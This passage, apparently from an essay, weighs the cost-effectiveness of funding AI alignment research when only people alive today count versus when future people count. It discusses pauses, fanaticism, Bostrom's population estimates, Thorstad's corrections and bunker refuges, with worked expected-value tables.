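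A funder who counts only living people also can't treat every acceleration of AI as pure harm, as a longtermist might. An alignment programme that helps developers build powerful systems a year sooner adds to the danger if the developers are not ready. But if those systems would soon end most deaths from disease and ageing, getting them a year sooner could save up to 62 million people. If the risk of catastrophe is already 20%, that benefit would outweigh an added risk of up to about 0.6 percentage points. The true benefit is probably smaller, because new treatments take years to test and distribute.

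#### The price of waiting for a long shot

Holding AI back until a slow programme finishes is much harder to justify. Suppose the programme needs 15 years, launching now carries a 20% risk, and nothing else improves in the meantime. About 11% of today's people would die during the wait. On Bostrom's assumptions about lifespan, the delay would be worthwhile only if the programme had at least a 46% chance of removing the whole risk. Christiano gives ARC's most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success. If the risk is 5%, even certain success would not justify a 15-year delay. Progress elsewhere or doubt about the 1,400-year lifespan would strengthen the case for waiting, but if only living people count, one programme that will probably fail is a poor reason for a long delay.

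Funding speculative alignment research is a different decision from pausing AI. A $100 million grant does not stop anyone from building AI, so the 170,000 deaths a day should not be counted against it unless the programme causes a delay, for example by persuading a government to wait for its results. Opposing a pause is also no reason to oppose the research, because even someone who wants AI as soon as possible should welcome anything that makes an early launch less dangerous. Someone who shares Häggström's fears has an even stronger reason to fund the research.

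Bostrom's advice on pauses affects which research to fund. He recommends developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before using it at full scale ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. In his scenarios, the risk nearly halves in the first 16 months after that point, a reduction that would take more than 12 years at the 5% yearly rate he assumes for some of the earlier periods. If these assumed rates are roughly right, work that needs access to the finished system is better left until then, while mathematical theory that takes a decade has to start now to be ready for the pause.

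Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could push development into military projects or less cooperative countries, or become a permanent ban. Funding a few theorists carries little of that risk, and their results would be available whether or not governments ever agree to a pause.

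## Whether fanaticism enters only with astronomical future value

The $100 million programme has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of preventing extinction in the favourable case and a 1 in 25 million chance in the unfavourable one. A funder who accepts odds like these may not be a fanatic in the narrower sense philosophers use, though many people would call her one.

### What philosophers mean by fanaticism

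*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor with $2,000. She can give it to a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria, or to research on building computers out of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research will almost certainly fail, but success would allow infinitely many happy lives. Under expected value theory, she should fund the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

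Wilkinson's definition of fanaticism doesn't need infinite prizes:

For any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that a chance ε of getting V, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain.

A fanatic holds that for every probability, however small, some prize would be large enough to justify the gamble. Taking one long shot for one large prize therefore does not commit someone to fanaticism.

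*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) calls almost the same view recklessness and shows how easily a person can come to accept it. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9% of the time, which looks like an excellent trade. The devil then repeats the offer, each time multiplying the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the man's ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and he dies that night.

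Each trade looked good because it gave up only a sliver of probability for a vastly larger prize, but the whole series was a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of risky choices has one of three unwelcome implications. If the theory is reckless, the whole series is worth taking. If it is timid, some trade of this kind is not worth taking. Otherwise, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

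#### The price of rejecting fanaticism

The simplest way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how good things can get. Near the limit, even a huge improvement adds almost nothing. But then the value of helping people today depends on how much good the universe already contains, including how well life went in ancient Egypt or in galaxies nobody can reach. Wilkinson finds it absurd that a donor might need to study Egyptology before choosing a charity. Other philosophers have attacked this argument, and he answers them in a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

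A limit also makes people extremely cautious about good outcomes. Suppose one coin toss gives you either ten billion happy years or an hour of misery, and another gives you either 10^80 happy years or an hour and one second of misery. If ten billion years is close to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years, so the first toss is the better choice.

Another approach is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. The simplest version fails because every outcome is improbable if you describe it in enough detail. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the extreme best and worst outcomes of a gamble, except to break ties. Their version still oddly implies that creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

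#### The price of accepting it

Recklessness has its own paradoxes. One arises in the St Petersburg gamble, which yields 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so a reckless person prefers the gamble to any prize it can yield, and would want to trade whatever she won for another ticket.

Reckless people also become obsessed with infinity. If a tiny chance of a long enough life is better than any ordinary good, the same chance of eternal life must be better too. A reckless person would therefore give money to a stranger who promised heaven rather than to any hospital, unless completely certain that the stranger was lying.

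Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism anyway, partly because our intuitions about small chances are poor. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. This is a reason to distrust the intuition that fanaticism must be wrong, but it isn't evidence that fanaticism is right. A summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a middle position called permissivism, which allows a person's preferences to be incomplete and so neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.

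### Bostrom's figures and Matthews's objection

This puzzle matters to donors mainly because Bostrom's estimates of the future population put enormous value at stake. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) describes Bostrom's cautious scenario, in which a billion people live on Earth for another billion years. That is 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

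In a passage that Matthews quoted in 2015, Bostrom gives his larger estimate, 10^52 lives, only a 1% chance of being correct. He still finds that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. His inputs give 10^30, so the stated figure is too low by a factor of ten billion, but correcting it doesn't change his conclusion.

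Matthews complained that an argument like this could justify almost anything. In his example, excerpted in the blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), a wizard says humanity will die out unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. Even if you think there is only a 10^-17 percent chance he is right, the expected number of future lives is so large that the argument implies you should pay. Matthews also objected that people make these probabilities up, which makes the argument seem more precise than it is.

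Alexander answered in *Stop Adding Zeroes* that invented numbers are still useful if they are believable. His example is a calculation by 80,000 Hours about medical careers. A typical doctor adds about 4 years of healthy life to her patients each year, while donating a tenth of her $150,000 salary to the best charities would add about 300. Even if the first number were fifty times too low, her donations would still do more good than her work. He thought Matthews's 10^-66 was not believable. He also pointed out that scientists know the yearly chance of a giant asteroid strike fairly well, and it is far above 10^-66. Someone who dismisses AI risk with a tiny probability therefore still has to answer the same argument about asteroids.

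The institute that Matthews used as his example did not endorse the argument either. According to *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, invented Pascal's mugging as an unsolved puzzle about decisions, and the institute had rejected that way of arguing for donations years before.

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026), who now works for Coefficient Giving, says it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" in 2015. He regrets dismissing the technology but doesn't return to the argument about tiny probabilities, and he could have been right about that argument even though he was wrong about AI. If AI is as dangerous as he now thinks possible, defenders of alignment research have less need of Bostrom's numbers, because the chance of saving people alive today is larger.

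### Whether living people can supply an unlimited prize

Fanaticism in the formal sense requires payoffs that can grow as fast as their probability shrinks. If only people now alive count, and each can lose only the rest of an ordinary life, the payoff cannot exceed 8.2 billion lives. Saving one person for certain is then better than any chance below 1 in 8.2 billion of saving everyone.

Under this limit, the wizard's offer isn't worth taking. If he can save only people now alive, his $10 spell costs about $12 billion per expected life saved, more than 800 times what the US government would pay. He can't improve the offer by promising to save more people, because it already covers everyone alive.

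A funder can therefore use expected value to compare alignment grants without accepting fanaticism. She could count every life equally up to 8.2 billion and give no weight to additional lives. This rule is timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, but it gives the same answer as expected value theory for every grant that affects only living people.

It does require her to value lives in proportion to their number, however many there are. Someone who thinks saving everybody is only a tenth as good as 8.2 billion separate rescues would need a tenfold higher chance of success, so a $10 million grant would have to offer a chance of 1 in 410,000, instead of 1 in 4.1 million, to pass the charity bar.

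Counting only people alive today does not quite rule out fanaticism, since the devil's ticket case involves just one living man. Wilkinson lists narrow person-affecting views among those that can lead to fanatical choices, because they too allow outcomes to be better without limit. Bostrom's 1,400-year lifespans would cause little trouble here, because they raise the stakes only 35-fold. But a funder who thinks AI could keep everyone now alive going for a billion years would see about 8 × 10^18 years of life at stake, eight times as many as in Bostrom's cautious scenario for all future generations.

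To keep fanaticism out, she has to hold that extra years eventually stop adding much to a life. Beckstead and Thomas doubt this, though they find it more plausible for years of happy life than for most other goods. Otherwise she can exclude billion-year lifespans as too speculative, but that is a judgement about evidence and gives no formal limit.

Moral uncertainty can also make astronomical numbers decisive again. Suppose a funder is 99.9% sure that only living people count. If she weighs moral views as she weighs other uncertainties, the remaining 0.1% multiplied by 10^52 lives is still 10^49 lives, which outweighs everything else. Beckstead and Thomas prove more generally that, under the popular approach of applying expected utility to moral uncertainty, anyone who gives any credence to recklessness must be reckless. Some other approaches avoid this problem. A funder who wants to rely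 on the interests of living people needs to use one of those approaches or treat those interests as a separate test that a project must pass.

### A grant that will almost certainly save nobody

Some people's objection has nothing to do with unlimited prizes. They think it is foolish to spend money on something that will almost certainly achieve nothing. This worry can arise even if future people don't count, because a $10 million grant passes the American government bar if it has a 1 in 480 million chance of preventing extinction. A road-safety project with the same cost and the same expected benefit looks very different:

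| | Road-safety project | Alignment grant that just passes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 1 in 480 million | 1 in 480 million |
| Chance of saving anyone | about 50% | 1 in 480 million |
| Americans saved if it works | usually one or two | 340 million |

If the road project prevents 0.7 deaths on average, and those deaths are independent, the chance that it prevents at least one is 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50%.

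Each citizen who pays gets the same cut in her own risk of dying from either project, so her interest in her own survival gives her no reason to prefer the road. The government bar is based on what people will pay for such cuts, so applying it means treating the two projects alike. An official might still prefer the road because it will probably help somebody, but that reason goes beyond each citizen's interest in her own survival.

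One good reason is that an agency can learn from road projects. After rebuilding a hundred junctions, it can count the crashes and stop building the designs that failed, whereas it may never find out which of a hundred alignment grants, if any, reduced the risk. It should therefore trust its estimates for the grants less and require a larger margin before funding them. An official's wish to have personally made a difference is a weaker reason, because it concerns the official's own record more than anyone's safety.

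#### Ignoring small chances altogether

A rule against acting on very small chances would also forbid ordinary precautions. Shulman and Thornley cite a figure of about 41,000 road deaths a year in the United States, or a 1 in 2.9 million chance of death per person per day. A driver who ignored chances below one in a million would not wear a seat belt on any given day.

One could fairly reply that she drives every day, so her lifetime risk is more like 1%. Wilkinson discusses a related argument by the philosopher Bradley Monton, who says that maximising expected value works well over a long run of gambles, but that each of us lives only once and won't face enough of them for an extreme long shot to pay off. Wilkinson answers that this reasoning may be sensible for running one's own life, but that how well the world goes depends on the choices of many people. Across all their gambles, some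 of the long shots will succeed.

Defenders of alignment research often say something similar, that each grant is one part of a larger effort with a sizeable chance of success. Whether this is true depends on how good the grants are. Suppose the field spends $10 billion in total and the return stays the same throughout:

| Quality of the grants | Cost per percentage point | Chance that $10 billion prevents extinction |
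|---|---|---|
| Just pass the government bar | $48 trillion | 1 in 480,000 |
| Just pass the charity bar | $410 billion | 1 in 4,100 |
| As good as the favourable case | $33 billion | 1 in 330 |

If every grant were like the favourable case, it would be reasonable to reply that each is part of a larger effort. A 1 in 330 chance of saving everybody is small, but people insure their houses against less likely events. If every grant only just passed the government bar, that reply would fail, because the whole field would almost certainly achieve nothing. Pooling the grants with similarly unlikely projects against other dangers would hardly help, since a government would need about 480 million such projects to expect one success. The only remaining defence of such weak grants is that each citizen gets safety at a price she would accept.

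Someone who still wants a threshold has to decide what it applies to. In the favourable case, the four factors are 5%, 1%, 20% and 30%. Hardly anyone would treat a 1% chance as zero, but the product of the four is about 1 in 33,000. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and applies to each programme, the favourable case fails. But ten similar programmes in one budget would together have a chance of about 1 in 3,300 and would pass. The result would then depend on how officials group the programmes, which makes no difference to the people at risk.

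A 1 in 480 million chance is still not a good reason by itself to spend $10 million. Nobody can reliably estimate a chance that small, or even be sure that the grant does more good than harm. But this is a problem of evidence, and a funder can deal with it by requiring a much higher chance.

### When one option swamps all the others

The most serious worry about astronomical numbers is that they leave no room for anything else. The break-even chance for a $10 million grant, at the charity price of $5,000 a life, falls as the number of lives at stake rises:

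| Lives at stake | Chance needed to match the best charities |
|---|---|
| 8.2 billion people now alive | 1 in 4.1 million |
| 10^16, Bostrom's cautious scenario | 2 in 10 trillion |
| 10^52, his larger estimate | 2 × 10^-49 |

Alexander's figures help show how small the last two chances are. He puts the chance that a tornado picks up a given person in any particular second at 10^-12, five times the chance in the second row. The chance in the third row is about the chance that everything in his story happens except the two lottery wins, which leaves the tornado, the meteorite, the terrorists and the tied election.

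This is a problem for anyone who uses Alexander's reply to defend the astronomical argument. He is surely right that nobody should attach numbers like 10^-66 to a real project. But if every believable chance is far above 2 × 10^-49, and 10^52 lives are at stake, then every project with a believable chance of reducing the risk beats malaria nets, and so does the wizard's spell. A longtermist can still rank projects by how much they cut the risk, but no amount of present suffering would change her mind. If $10 million could save all 8.2 billion people from some other cause of death, she should still prefer to spend it on an alignment grant with a 1 in 10^42 chance of preventing extinction.

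When only living people count, the options are close enough in cost-effectiveness for evidence to decide between them. In the favourable case, the programme saves lives for about $400 each, compared with $5,000 for the charities. But if a donor has overestimated the programme's chance of success by a factor of thirteen, the charities would save more lives for the same money.

#### What a longtermist government would ask of its citizens

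When Shulman and Thornley object that voters would not accept longtermist sacrifices, they are objecting to letting the value of future lives swamp present costs. On Bostrom's cautious estimate of the number of future lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would justify spending $1.4 quadrillion at the American value per life, or about 47 years of American output.

They argue that the burden would be heavy in practice as well as in principle. A government that took this view could pay scientists large salaries to stay away from technologies that carry even a very small risk. It could build underground colonies whose permanent residents train to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, many kinds of medical care, parks and the arts. Very cautious regulation would also deprive living people of some new medicines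 that might have saved them.

Shulman and Thornley conclude that longtermists should ask governments only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. They warn against counting all future people in the cost per life saved and then comparing that figure with what officials normally pay to save a life. Matheny's asteroid paper makes this comparison, and a government that funded every project justified this way would spend far more than its citizens would accept.

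They also think longtermists would lose little by this restraint, because the measures that reduce the risk most, including AI safety research, already pass the ordinary test, and each further billion achieves much less than the one before. Such sharply diminishing returns are less certain for alignment than for pandemics. Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, so the project that matters could be one that a cautious government declined to fund.

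#### Whether the future is worth that much

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that a future with more happy lives is better, but claims that the usual calculations overstate the value of preventing extinction by many orders of magnitude.

His first complaint concerns Bostrom's "mere" millionth of a percentage point, which Bostrom's calculation treats as an extra 1 in 100 million chance of surviving for the full billion years. To have even that chance of surviving ten million centuries, humanity would need to keep the risk of extinction below about 2 in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15% to 20%, so this seemingly tiny improvement requires the risk to fall about 100,000-fold and stay there. People today might reduce the risk in their own century, but they have little control over the risk a million centuries from now.

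Thorstad also objects that the usual calculations ignore other dangers. A person saved from one catastrophe may have descendants who die in the next. If ten billion people live in each century, and the risk of extinction is the same r in every later century, then surviving this one is worth

10^12 × [1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = 10^12 / r years of life

At a risk of 20% a century, this comes to 5 × 10^12 years, only about 15 times the total years that people now alive have left. At 1% a century, it is about 300 times that total. The stakes reach 10^16 years only if the risk falls to about 1 in 10,000 a century.

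Applied to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work on engineered pandemics, with their $250 billion buying a 1% cut in this century's biological risk alone, the correction has a large effect:

| Method | Published cost per life-year | With a total risk of 20% a century | With a total risk of 1% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.125 to $5 | $250 to $10,000 | $13 to $500 |
| Pathogen research | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |
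| Past attacks and wars | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

The upper survey figures are ten times higher than Thorstad's own. He takes the lowest survey risk to be 0.5%, but the published $5 figure comes from a risk of 0.05%. Only the more optimistic survey figures at the 1% risk compare well with his benchmark of about $100 per life-year for global health charities.

Oddly, this means pessimism weakens the longtermist case. The more dangerous someone thinks every century will be, the shorter the future she should expect, and the less there is to gain by surviving this century. But a higher risk from AI strengthens the case based on benefits to people alive today, because a given programme then saves more of them.

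Longtermists may reply that we live in an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall to a very low level for good. Thorstad mostly sets this reply aside in this paper. It is easier to believe about AI than about pandemics, since a superintelligent system that did what people wanted could help them deal with the other dangers. But the risk would have to fall very far and stay low for thousands of centuries, and nobody has much evidence about whether it will. The case for alignment research based on living people doesn't depend on this forecast, but the astronomical case does, as well as on a moral view about future people.

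### Programmes that pass only when future people count

Shulman and Thornley give the refuge as an example of a project that does little for people now alive. A refuge is a bunker whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Suppose one costs $100 million, holds 1,000 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving them when everyone else dies. That is $100 million per living person saved in expectation, which fails both the government bar and the charity bar. If the survivors' descendants repopulated the world, the same refuge would be one of the most cost-effective projects available.

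Some ordinary risk-reduction work also depends on future people to match the best charities, which save a year of life for about $83. The costs below use Thorstad's formula for future people, and assume that the refuge's survivors rebuild quickly:

| Programme | Cost per life-year, living people only | Future people included, 20% risk a century | Future people included, 1% risk a century |
|---|---|---|---|
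| $100 million alignment programme, favourable case | $10 | $0.67 | $0.03 |
| Lewis's spending against all extinction risks | $4,000 | $200 | $10 |
| $100 million alignment programme, unfavourable case | $7,600 | $500 | $25 |
| The refuge | $2.5 million | $0.02 | $0.001 |

The favourable case passes whether we count only people alive today or future people as well. Lewis's spending and the unfavourable case both fail if we count only people alive today. If we also count future people, they still fail when the risk in every future century is 20%, but pass when it is 1%.

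A donor can fund programmes like these two without accepting Bostrom's numbers, though she does need to care about future people. The unfavourable case matches the charities if humanity can expect about 3,000 more years with ten billion people alive, which is far less than a billion years on Earth or a civilisation spread across the stars. The chance of success in that case is still only 1 in 25 million, so she may be wrong about the odds, but her reasoning would not require her to pay the wizard.

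Shulman and Thornley's whole package also fails the charity bar for living people, but the American government can justify it without counting future ones.

Refuges could also get public money without a longtermist government. Shulman and Thornley suggest that agencies should count what citizens would pay to honour their moral commitments, as the US Department of Justice did when it counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would each give $5 a year for the sake of later generations, that would total $1.65 billion, enough for extensive refuges. Americans may be willing to give this much. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which the share of people who thought extinction was uniquely bad, compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked them to consider the long-term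 consequences.

In alignment research, the clearest candidates for this group are programmes that will take most of a century to matter. A theory that prevents an AI disaster in 2110 would save very few people who are alive now. A long pause in AI development could also belong here, since it would mostly benefit people not yet born, while much of the harm would fall on people who are old or sick today.
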